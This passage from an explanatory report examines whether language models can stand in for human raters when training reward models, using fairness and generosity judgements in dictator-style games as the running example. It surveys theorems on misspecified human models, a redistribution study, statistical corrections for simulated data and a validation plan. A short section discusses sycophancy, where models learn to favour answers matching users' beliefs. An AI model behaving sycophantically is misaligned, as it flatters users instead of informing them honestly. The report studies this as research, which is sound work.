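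A planner doesn't know the true figure when making the decision, so they compare the forecast's distance from the threshold with the errors in similar past forecasts. The forecast is 7.4 points above a threshold of 35% and 22.4 points above a threshold of 20%. GPT-4's forecasts of single experiments were off by about 15 points on average, so the 7.4-point margin is clearly too small. The 22.4-point margin is larger than the average error, but not larger than every error in the benchmark.

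Sometimes the relevant figure is the share of people who act a certain way, rather than the average. Suppose the cooperative's arrangement collapses if more than 30% of members give nothing, because the others then feel exploited. GPT-4 forecast that 22.3% of people would give nothing, but 34.7% did, so the arrangement would survive under the forecast and collapse in reality. If the arrangement needed only 10% of members to give half, the forecast of 15.7% would be too low but would still lead to the right conclusion.

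Ranking two answers works the same way, with a threshold at a reward difference of zero. A bias of 1.6 changes the choice when the true difference is −1, because the estimate becomes +0.6, but not when the true difference is −3, because the estimate is still negative at −1.4. The same bias can therefore be harmless on questions where people largely agree but reverse the ranking on close ones, which probably include many questions about fair shares.

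### Why behaviour alone doesn't reveal the bias

The developer in the bonus example sees only picks that fit a weight of 0.3. Raters with a human weight of −0.5 and a bias of 0.8 produce those picks, but so would unbiased raters with a weight of 0.3. The developer can't determine which is true by collecting more comparisons of the same kind.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They model a person as a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is how those wants lead to actions, including through habits and mistakes. Even an observer who knows the person's behaviour perfectly still has to infer both. The first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Someone who keeps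 all ten dollars may want money and act sensibly, may want to give it away and reliably do the opposite, or may want nothing at all and keep the money by reflex.

Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and planner together, and assume a programming language in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. Three absurd explanations are then among the simplest available:

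- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the observed behaviour regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and does it.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do at each moment, and fails every time.

In addition, any sensible explanation has a mirror image of about the same complexity, in which the person wants the reverse of everything and is systematically bad at getting it. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a set of values from its opposite. One conjecture is that sensible explanations are also more complex than the absurd ones, because they have to specify how strong each human bias is and when it operates, which takes a lot of information.

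The paper proposes adding normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that can't be derived from observation alone. People make them constantly. For example, most people who see a dictator leave five dollars assume that the dictator meant to. The result therefore doesn't rule out value learning, but a developer who wants to call the 0.8 a bias needs something outside the simulated comparisons to judge it against, such as a set of human judgements that the developer has decided to trust.

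### When small errors stay small

Armstrong and Mindermann place no limits on how people can be irrational. In practice, researchers start from a model of people that is roughly right, usually noisy rationality, in which people choose better options more often but not always, as in the Bradley–Terry rule. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask how much a small error in such a model can distort the inferred reward.

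In their setting, a learner watches a person act, assumes a model of how people act on a given reward, and picks the reward parameters that make those actions most likely. They measure the gap between the model and the person by KL divergence, which is zero when both give every action the same probability. They measure the error in the inferred values by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters, and assume that only one set of parameters fits the data best.

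Hong and colleagues' negative result covers every decision problem with continuous actions, every assumed model and every set of recorded actions. However small a divergence from the model is allowed, a person could stay within it in every situation and under every reward, and be more likely to take each recorded action than any other, yet the squared error would exceed half of its largest possible value. The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the recorded actions. Hong and colleagues argue that real people are unlikely to differ from a model in such a contrived way.

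The positive result needs an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as a reward parameter rises, an action that has started to become less likely never becomes more likely again. If the assumed model and the real person both satisfy this with a constant c above zero, then

average squared error ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

The average on the left is over possible sets of recorded actions, and the average on the right is over the situations the person encounters under the true reward. Because the bound applies to the squared error, the divergence has to fall to a quarter of its value to halve the bound on the parameter error.

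Hong and colleagues tested this with simulated agents that were short-sighted or overconfident in grid mazes, and with a computer game in which players land a spacecraft. For the game, they also recorded ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. In each case, the inferred reward became more accurate as the model of the player improved, and no small modelling error made the inferred reward badly wrong. They give a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails, so that condition can't be assumed.

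A Bradley–Terry rule with a single weight on generosity satisfies the condition if the weight stays within a fixed range and the two answers differ in generosity. So in the bonus example, simulated raters who chose almost as people do could cause only a small error in the learned weight. Moving the weight from −0.5 to +0.3 took a large change in the share of raters who preferred the equal split, from 27% to 65%.

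Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion, partly because they measure error differently. Their distance between two reward functions is 0 when both give the same ranking of all possible ways of behaving, and 1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other. It ignores how strong the preferences are.

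Suppose human raters have a weight of −0.05 on generosity and simulated raters have +0.05. About 47.5% of the first group and 52.5% of the second prefer the equal split, so the two groups behave almost alike. The squared error in the weight is 0.01, which is tiny on Hong and colleagues' measure, but the distance on Skalse and Abate's measure is 1, the maximum. Both measures describe the mistake reasonably, because the two weights are close together but have opposite signs.

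Skalse and Abate's main negative theorem is based on cases like this. It applies to any model in which behaviour changes continuously with reward, such as noisy rationality, when the possible reward functions include all those of some fixed size. Unless the model matches the observed behaviour perfectly, no degree of closeness between them guarantees a distance below 1.

Two further theorems concern mistakes about a model's settings. If the learner is even slightly wrong about how much people discount the future, the standard models can't guarantee that the distance between the inferred values and the true ones will be below 0.5, and at 0.5 the two are nearly unrelated. This holds wherever people's actions affect what happens next. The same is true if the learner is slightly wrong about what people's actions lead to. But *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper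 by the same two researchers, had shown that being wrong about how noisy people's choices are doesn't affect the ranking.

Skalse and Abate make three fair criticisms of the more optimistic result: a small squared distance can hide opposite preferences, real data rarely single out one best-fitting reward function, and nobody has established how often strong log-concavity holds. But their own theorems concern worst-case guarantees, including for people who are almost indifferent, and don't show that large errors are typical. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the possible reward functions or using a probabilistic definition might give better results. Their theorems about discounting and consequences also have little bearing on a rater who compares two finished answers, because the comparison doesn't involve a sequence of actions over time. These theorems matter more for systems that learn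 values from long sequences of behaviour.

For simulated feedback, the two analyses seem compatible. A slightly wrong rater model will produce slightly wrong weights, which reverse rankings only where people barely prefer one option to the other. Hard optimisation can still turn such a reversal into consistent behaviour, because a large k magnifies small differences in reward. Knowing what kind of error to expect also helps. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which assuming the wrong model of a person damaged inference far more than the person's irrationality did. By the same logic, a biased rater may be quite usable if the developer has measured its bias.

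### A redistribution rule learned from simulated players

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind trained a policy on simulated people and then tested it with real people. They used an investment game with four players and ten rounds. In every round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same number, between 2 and 10. Each player decides how many coins to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a redistribution mechanism determines how much each player gets back.

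Training a mechanism directly on people would have been too slow and expensive, so the researchers built simulated players. They trained neural networks on pilot data from roughly 4,000 participants to predict how much a player would contribute next. They had also found that people's votes depended most on their payout relative to the coins they started with, so they made the probability that a simulated player would vote for one mechanism over another a logistic function of the difference in that relative payout. This function has the same form as the Bradley–Terry rule. A learning system then searched for the mechanism that would win the most simulated votes.

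Finally, new groups of people in the United Kingdom and the United States played under both the learned mechanism and a rival, then voted on which to play again for money.

| Rival mechanism | Share voting for the learned mechanism |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 66.2% |
| Each player's own contribution, plus 60% | 60.8% |
| Payment by the fraction of one's coins contributed | 54.5% |
| Mechanism trained on rational simulated players | 57.2% |
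| Human referees, trained and paid per vote | 63.3% |

Like the third rival, the learned mechanism rewarded players for contributing a large fraction of what they had, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half. It didn't win when the other three players started with only 2 coins each. There it got 47.4% of the votes against the third rival, which was not reliably different from an even split.

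The fourth rival is the most informative because it shows the harm a wrong model of people can do. Koster and colleagues replaced the imitations of people with players who adjusted their contributions to maximise their own earnings, but kept the rest of the training the same, including the human-based voting rule. Under unequal starting amounts, the resulting mechanism paid out mainly to the three poorer players. When real people played, the richest player soon stopped contributing and the whole group earned less. When everyone started with 10 coins, people liked this mechanism about as much as the one trained on imitations of people, so the wrong model was accurate enough for that case.

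This is encouraging for simulated people in general, but less so for language models as raters, because the simulated players learned from thousands of people playing the same game, and a language model that developers only prompt has had no such training. The researchers also tested the result on people, so a serious error in the simulation would have shown up in the votes.

The mechanism also learned what was popular with voters, who had a stake in the outcome. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a method that maximises votes can favour a majority at a minority's expense, and they present it as a research tool rather than a way to govern. *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (2022), a published criticism, objects to the label "Democratic AI" and describes the approach as essentially experimental economics combined with machine learning.

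### Biases that human raters share

The case against simulated raters is weaker if human raters have similar biases, of which sycophancy is the best-documented example. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and others, which found that people tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after accounting for how truthful the answers are. Shapira's team treats such preferences as a source of sycophancy, and sees its own analysis as some support for replacing human feedback with explicit rules or supervision by models.

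Adding more raters doesn't remove a bias that many of them share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) illustrates this with hypothetical figures. If 20% of labels come from raters who are 15 percentage points too likely to choose a certain kind of answer, the overall probability of choosing it is 3 points too high, however many raters there are. Raising a probability from 50% to 53% adds about 0.12 to the difference in reward. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful working conditions shift raters' preferences towards emotionally validating answers. They haven't tested this, but the arithmetic applies to any shared bias.

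In the bonus example, a shift of 3 points among human raters would change the learned weight from −0.5 to about −0.43, which would not change the ranking. A developer choosing between human and simulated raters should therefore compare the sizes of their biases, since both will have some. Simulated raters are at a disadvantage if a single model supplies every label, because its bias affects all of them, while people's individual biases partly cancel when they point in different directions. Using several models helps only if their biases differ.

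Human raters can also be unrepresentative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite earlier findings that annotators' beliefs and identities affect which language they label as toxic, and that labels in common datasets best match the views of Western, white, young and college-educated people. Because views of fairness differ so much between countries, a system trained on a narrow pool of raters could also learn to value generosity more or less than most people do.

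### Whether anyone has traced the error through training

Each step in the fifth premise has some support, but the evidence concerns different traits. Research on sycophancy connects raters' preferences, rewards and behaviour, and the experiment with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model followed the same trait from preference pairs into a trained model. The redistribution study showed that a wrong model of people can produce a worse policy, but the error in that study was about rational self-interest.

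The closest evidence on inequity aversion itself comes from people. In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through vicarious learning*, Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2024) had 200 participants accept or reject ultimatum-game offers on behalf of someone else, called the teacher. After each decision, participants saw what the teacher would have preferred, which the researchers had set in advance. For half of the participants, the teacher also wanted to reject offers that unfairly favored the teacher. Those participants later became more likely to reject such offers when their own money was at stake, and the others did not.

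The model that best described the learning assumed that participants inferred the teacher's general dislike of being behind and of being ahead, much like alpha and beta, instead of memorising a response to each offer. So feedback from a teacher with unusual fairness preferences can change a learner's own choices, at least in people.

None of these experiments traces a bias about altruism from simulated raters into a trained model. A direct test would start with one language model and one set of paired answers about dividing money, have people and a simulated rater each label all the pairs, and train a reward model on each set of labels. Comparing the weights that the two reward models learn for generosity would give an estimate of b. Training the language model against each reward model, at several levels of optimisation pressure, would then show how much of the difference reaches the advice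 users receive.

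## Correcting simulated feedback with human data

The last of the six premises, that developers cannot correct the bias cheaply, is false for one average in one setting, because answers from a few hundred people are enough to measure the error and remove it. Finding a correction that works for many questions and populations is much harder, because a model's errors differ between settings.

### Subtracting the measured error

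Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general way to combine many cheap predictions with a few real measurements. To estimate an average, a researcher takes three steps:

1. Have the model predict the outcome for a large number of cases, and average the predictions.
2. For a small sample of people, collect both the real outcome and the model's prediction. The average difference between the two is the model's error.
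3. Subtract that error from the average in the first step.

With N predictions in the first step and n people in the second, the 95% confidence interval around the result is

± 1.96 × √(variance of the individual errors / n + variance of the predictions / N)

The method works no matter how inaccurate the model is, and the researcher doesn't need to know how the model makes its predictions. But the people in the small sample must come from the same population as the simulated ones, and the model must not have learned from the sampled people's answers.

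Suppose a model simulates 10,000 dictators from descriptions of different people, and their gifts average 42.4%, the same as GPT-4's forecasts. The true average is 30.6%. A researcher also recruits 400 real dictators, who happen to give 31.5% on average, while the model's simulated gifts for the same 400 people average 43.0%. The measured error is 11.5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 42.4 − 11.5 = 30.9%.

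The width of the interval depends on how much the individual errors vary. This calculation assumes that real and simulated gifts each have a standard deviation of 30 points, roughly what the real gifts in the dictator-game benchmark imply, and that a person's real and simulated gifts have a correlation of 0.3. The individual errors then have a standard deviation of √(30² + 30² − 2 × 0.3 × 30 × 30), or about 35.5 points. The corrected estimate is 30.9% ± 3.5, which includes the true figure. The uncorrected estimate is 42.4% ± 0.6, a narrower interval that excludes the true figure.

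The correction removes the bias, but the researcher would have had a slightly more precise estimate from the 400 people alone. Their average is 31.5% ± 2.9, a narrower interval than the corrected one. At a correlation of 0.3, giving the simulated gifts full weight adds more noise than it removes.

### What the best weighting can save

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe a version of the method that gives the predictions less weight when they are less informative:

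estimate = people's average − λ × (average prediction for those people − average prediction for the simulated crowd)

A λ of 1 gives the method above, and a λ of 0 ignores the model. Let s be the standard deviation of people's outcomes, t that of the predictions, and r the correlation between the two across individuals. With unlimited simulated data, the variance of the estimate is

(s² + λ²t² − 2λrst) / n

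This variance is smallest when λ = rs/t, where it equals s²(1 − r²)/n. That is a fraction r² lower than the variance from using the people alone, where r is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.3 the reduction is 9%, so 364 people and an unlimited number of simulated ones give as precise an estimate as 400 people alone.

The table shows how many people a researcher with a model needs to match the precision of 400 people without one, if real and simulated outcomes vary equally.

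| Correlation with real individuals | People needed, full weight | People needed, best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 560 | 364 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 300 |
| 0.7 | 240 | 204 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 76 |

Actual savings have been small, near the top of the table. In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) propose treating people as the standard and a model's predictions as extra, possibly informative observations. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska's team added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, and that the combined data were worth at most 11,275 human decisions. They also cite a study by Krsteski and others in which adding simulated answers to 100 human ones in two large social surveys raised the effective sample size by 14% at best.

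Better models may not reduce the number of human participants needed much further, because individual people are hard to predict. GPT-5.4's best correlation with a stranger's choices between life stories was 0.36, which would reduce the required human sample by about 13%. The estimated ceiling of 0.38 would reduce it by 14%. A model can therefore identify the majority's preference nearly as well as possible and still replace few human participants.

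Even when predictions are much cheaper than human participants, most of a study's budget can still be best spent on people. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, describe an invented study with a budget of $5,000, in which each person costs $5 and each prediction one cent. Their best design spends $4,850 on 970 people and $150 on predictions. It makes the estimate of a treatment's effect nearly twice as informative as spending the whole budget on 1,000 people would. But the invented data have correlations of roughly 0.64 to 0.77, far above what the studies of moral dilemmas and social surveys imply.

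Hullman and colleagues object that, with all such methods, a researcher who has enough human data to measure a model's error reliably may already have enough to answer the original question. The data from the 400 dictators are enough for both. Simulation is therefore most useful when a developer can measure an error once and apply the correction to many later questions.

### How many people a model is worth on its own

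For those later questions, the developer has no new human answers and has to rely on the model. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) measures how far that reliance is justified.

They start from the fact that more simulated answers make an estimate more precise but not less biased. In one of their examples, 40% of people would say yes to a question, but 60% of the model's simulated people do. With six simulated answers, the confidence interval is wide enough to include the true 40% but too wide to be very informative. With 18 or more, it is narrow enough to exclude the true 40%.

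The researchers take questions that people have already answered and simulate more and more answers to each one until the intervals start to miss the human averages too often. They then adjust the number of answers they could use before that happened, because they deliberately widen the intervals. The result is the effective sample size, the number of real people whose answers would be about as informative as the model's.

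GPT-4o did best of eight models at simulating Americans' answers to 385 opinion questions, and its answers were about as informative as those of 58 people. When the models simulated students' answers to 412 school mathematics questions, each model's answers were only as informative as those of about 20 students or fewer. Generating a million answers would not raise these figures, because the limit comes from the difference between the model and the population.

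A cruder calculation makes GPT-4's forecasts of giving look even less valuable. They were off by about 15 points on average. If gifts within an experiment have a standard deviation of 30 points, the average gift of two or three participants would typically miss the true average by about as much, so a developer could have learned roughly as much from three people as from GPT-4 about giving in a new dictator game.

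### Finding a bias in what raters prefer

Correcting simulated preferences takes few people if the bias is large and the developer knows which bias to look for. In the $1,000 bonus example, 27% of human raters and 65% of simulated raters prefer the answer that recommends an equal split. The weight on generosity, for each $100 given to the colleague, is −0.5 for human raters and +0.3 for simulated ones.

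Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to logistic regression, which includes the Bradley–Terry rule with a single weight. Suppose every pair of answers differs by $200, as in the example. The developer measures a gap of 38 percentage points between simulated and human picks and subtracts it from the simulated 65%. The result, 27%, corresponds to a weight of −0.5.

With 100 human comparisons, each from a different person, the 95% interval for this weight would run from about −0.7 to −0.3, which is enough to show that the simulated raters' weight has the wrong sign. Even 25 comparisons would usually give the right sign, though by a small margin.

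The developer could then keep the simulated ratings for qualities such as clarity and subtract 0.8 from the reward for every $100 an answer recommends giving. This works if the bias is the same for every answer and the developer can measure how generous each answer is. Generosity is easy to measure in the bonus example, because each answer names an amount, but harder when an answer advises someone to care for an ageing parent or forgive a debt.

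A high overall rate of agreement can't replace this test. Hullman and colleagues cite simulations by Egami and others in which a model labelled 90% of items correctly. When the researchers used the labels in a regression as if people had produced them, the estimate was off by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. The results were this inaccurate because the labelling errors were related to the quantity under study. A simulated rater could likewise agree with people on 90% of pairs and err mostly in favour of generous answers.

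### Better simulations

Developers can also try to make the simulated people more realistic. Changing the prompt is the simplest approach, but it doesn't achieve much. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, had ten models take part in 12 classic studies, including one that compared dictator and ultimatum offers. They scored, from 0 to 1, how likely the simulated and human data were to support the same conclusion. Telling a model to act as a human participant brought no clear gain. Adding details such as age and occupation raised the score by 0.034 on average, and adding a life story as well made almost no further difference.

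Training on human data helps more. Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned a model and brought its distributions 26% closer to the human ones in entirely new experiments, and 71% closer when the model had already seen other conditions of the same experiment. The measure covers the whole distribution, so the gains could come from a better average, a more realistic spread or both. Nearly two thirds of the larger improvement depended on having data from the same experiment, and even the entirely new experiments came from the same broad collection of social science studies as the training data. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos et al., 2026) describes weaker performance on unfamiliar questions as a general limitation of fine-tuning on survey data.

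#### Profiles built from behaviour

*Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and gives it better descriptions of people. A language model reads how a participant played a game in an earlier experiment and scores the person from 0 to 10 on traits from the research literature, citing evidence for each score. Another model then plays a new version of the game as that person. The researchers choose the traits that most improve predictions in one set of experiments, then test them on new participants and new rules.

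The tests used three kinds of game. In public-goods games, people decide how much to pay into a shared account that benefits the whole group. In bargaining games, three people trade chips that are worth different amounts to each of them. In money-request games, two people each ask for a sum, and one can win a bonus, for example by asking for exactly one less than the other. A score of 100 means the simulation is about as close to the human results as another group of people would be, and 0 means it is no better than an uninformed guess.

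| Description given to the model | Public goods | Bargaining | Money request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | 40.5 | 12.2 |
| Best general-purpose persona | 18.6 | 50.8 | 37.1 |
| One trait from earlier behaviour | 65.5 | 77.5 | 73.5 |
| Every trait the record supports | 62.5 | 53.1 | 70.8 |

Predictions based on one well-chosen trait were at least as good as those based on a full profile. For public-goods games, that trait was how sharply a person cuts their contributions after others behave badly. Some other plausible traits, such as a tendency to make promises about future contributions, made the predictions worse than using no profile.

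The gains did not reliably carry over to another kind of game. When the researchers used money-request profiles to simulate public-goods games, the score fell to −68.0, from −1.0 without a profile. But profiles from the other two games improved the money-request simulations. Na and colleagues suggest this may be because repeated games and negotiations reveal more about a person than a single number does.

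The money-request score of 73.5 also has a weakness that matters for fairness ratings, because it compares requests pooled over many sets of rules. When the researchers compared simulated and human requests under each set of rules separately, the simulation without a profile did better than the one with profiles. The profiles had improved the overall mix of requests but placed many of them under the wrong rules. A simulated rater could fail in the same way, by preferring equal splits as often as people do but in the wrong cases.

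#### Measured social preferences

Social value orientation measures how much weight a person puts on someone else's payoff relative to their own. Researchers estimate it from a series of choices about dividing money, so it is close to what the dictator game measures. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the measured orientations of real participants and had the models play the centipede game. Two players take turns, and on each turn a player can either pass or take three quarters of a growing sum, which ends the game. If nobody takes the money in six turns, the players split it equally in one version and get nothing in the other.

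The researchers compared how often models and people took the money at each turn. With the measured orientations, the average error fell from 46 percentage points to 28 in the version with the equal split, and from 32 to 24 in the other. Individual models' errors fell by an average of 36% and 25%, respectively. Even after these improvements, a player who chose at random was closer to people than six of the eight models in the version that ends with nothing.

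This method carries information from one task to another, since the orientations come from dividing money and the predictions are about a different game. But the same people did both tasks, so a developer who wanted to simulate Kenyan raters would first have to measure the orientations of a sample of Kenyans.

#### Personas based on survey answers

Abels and colleagues focus mainly on differences between countries. They turn individual people's answers to the World Values Survey, on subjects such as religion, authority and trust, into short descriptions of each person's values. A model answers new questions as each of these people, and the researchers average the answers. In tests of 12 models on ten countries, these personas usually predicted national averages better than country labels or demographic details did. The gains were largest for countries that models tend to predict badly, such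 as Ghana.

The answers were still much less varied than people's, so the researchers added a separate correction for spread. If the model gives answer j, with numerical value v(j), a probability p(j), the corrected probability is proportional to

p(j)^(1/T) × exp(m × v(j))

A larger T spreads the probability more evenly over the answers, and the researchers choose m to keep the average the same. Suppose a model predicts that 25% of people will give nothing, 70% will give half and 5% will give everything, for an average gift of 40%. Setting T to 2 changes these figures to about 33%, 53% and 13% but keeps the average at 40%. If people really give 30% on average, the corrected spread is more realistic, but the average is still 10 percentage points too high.

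Abels and colleagues chose T for each question using only the other questions, and the corrected distributions were much closer to the human ones. The correction for spread therefore seems to work on new questions from the same survey. They did not test it on choices about real money or on pairs of chatbot answers.

#### What each remedy corrects

| Remedy | Average | Spread | Country differences | New settings |
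|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting measured error | Yes | Only if measured separately | With a human sample from each country | Needs new human data |
| Fine-tuning on past experiments | Improves the distribution as a whole | Improves the distribution as a whole | Not shown | Just over a third of the gain remains in new experiments |
| Profiles from behaviour | Improves the distribution as a whole | Improves the distribution as a whole | Not shown | New rules, yes; new kinds of game, unreliable |
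| Social value orientation | Partly | Partly | Not shown | Tested in two versions of one game |
| Personas from survey answers | Yes, in most cases | With a separate correction | Yes, in most cases | New questions in the same survey |

All five remedies need human data, and none of these studies tested its remedy on judgements of fair shares. For a developer who wants fairness ratings in several countries, the survey personas look like the most promising starting point, because they are the only one of the four better simulations shown to improve predictions for individual countries. The developer would still need to subtract any remaining error.

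### Why a correction may not transfer

Suppose a developer finds that a model overestimates giving by 12 points in one setting and subtracts 12 points everywhere. This improves the forecast only where the model overestimates by more than 6 points, and makes it worse elsewhere. It would have turned GPT-4's almost perfect forecast for the Spanish experiment labelled "helping others" into one 13 points too low.

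Differences between countries cause the same problem for ratings. Suppose simulated raters prefer the equal split 65% of the time whatever country the prompt names, while the real figure is 27% in one country and 60% in another. Subtracting the first country's 38-point error from the second country's rating would give 27%, which is 33 points too low, while the uncorrected rating was only 5 points too high. The spectator experiments, in which many more Norwegians than Americans were egalitarian, suggest that real differences could be large enough for this to matter.

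Reweighting can help if two countries' populations differ in ways the developer has measured, such as age or education, but not if people of the same age and education judge fairness differently in each country.

A good result in one setting can also come from memorization. Training data describes many classic experiments, so a model may do well on a published dictator game and badly on a new one. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies comparing models with people, of which only one tested the models on scenarios that couldn't have been in their training data. Accuracy also varies by subject. In a study by Cui, Li and Zhou, which Hullman and colleagues also cite, a model reproduced 77% of main effects overall but only 42% in studies of sensitive topics such as race and gender. *Validating language models as study participants*, a 2025 blog post, concludes that success on some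 tasks is not enough evidence to rely on a model for related ones.

### A minimal validation for fairness ratings

If a team wants simulated raters to compare answers about dividing money, and its users are in three countries, the following test is about the smallest that would justify using those raters.

1. **Choose the target.** The team decides whose judgements it wants and how large an error it will accept. Here it wants the views of adults in each country who have no stake in the division, and it will accept an error of 10 percentage points in the share who prefer the more generous answer.
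2. **Write new pairs of answers.** Each pair recommends two different divisions and is otherwise equally clear, accurate and polite. In half of the cases the inequality comes from luck, and in the other half from one person having done more work. None of the pairs should come from published experiments.
3. **Collect human comparisons.** With three countries and two sources of inequality, there are six groups of cases. The team collects 200 comparisons for each, or 1,200 in total, ideally all from different people.
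4. **Run the simulated rater on the same pairs.** It uses the exact prompt planned for training and sees each pair in both orders.
5. **Compare the results within each group.** The team checks the share preferring the generous answer, the weight on generosity, and whether the simulated raters disagree with one another about as much as people do.
6. **Test whether the correction transfers.** The team estimates the correction from five of the groups, applies it to the sixth, and repeats this until each group has been left out once.

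With 200 comparisons per group, the interval for each group's share is at most ±7 points, so a bias as large as the 38 points in the bonus example would be obvious. Showing that a bias is small takes more data. For the whole interval to lie within 10 points of zero, the measured gap could be no more than 3 points. With 800 comparisons per group, the interval would shrink to ±3.5 points, and the gap could be as large as 6.5 points.

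The replacement test that He and colleagues used on film ratings and political statements is a useful additional check on disagreement. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha (unrelated to the Fehr–Schmidt weight), which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The test shows whether the model fits into the group as a whole, but it could miss a bias that affects only a few kinds of case, so it can't replace the comparison within each group.

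The result of the sixth step determines how the team can use the simulated ratings. If a correction estimated on five groups works on the sixth group, the team has some reason to trust it in similar cases. If it fails, the team should use simulated ratings only for groups where it has human data, and rely on human ratings for the rest.

After the test, the team should keep sending a small random share of comparisons to people, say one in 50. Because the team knows each comparison's chance of being selected, it can use the human answers to keep correcting the simulated ones. It should repeat the full test when it changes the model or the prompt, since either change can affect the errors in the simulated answers.

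The initial test is cheap. The prices that Dubois and colleagues reported in 2023 imply about $300 per 1,000 human comparisons, so the test's 1,200 comparisons would cost $360. Paying a different person $5 for each comparison would raise the cost to $6,000. Extending the test to 60 countries and ten kinds of case would take 120,000 comparisons and cost between $36,000 and $600,000, which a large developer could easily afford. The sixth premise is therefore weak as a claim about money. The harder problem is that a developer can correct only the biases it thinks to measure. If it never varies how generous the answers are, it would not discover that its simulated raters prefer the generous ones.
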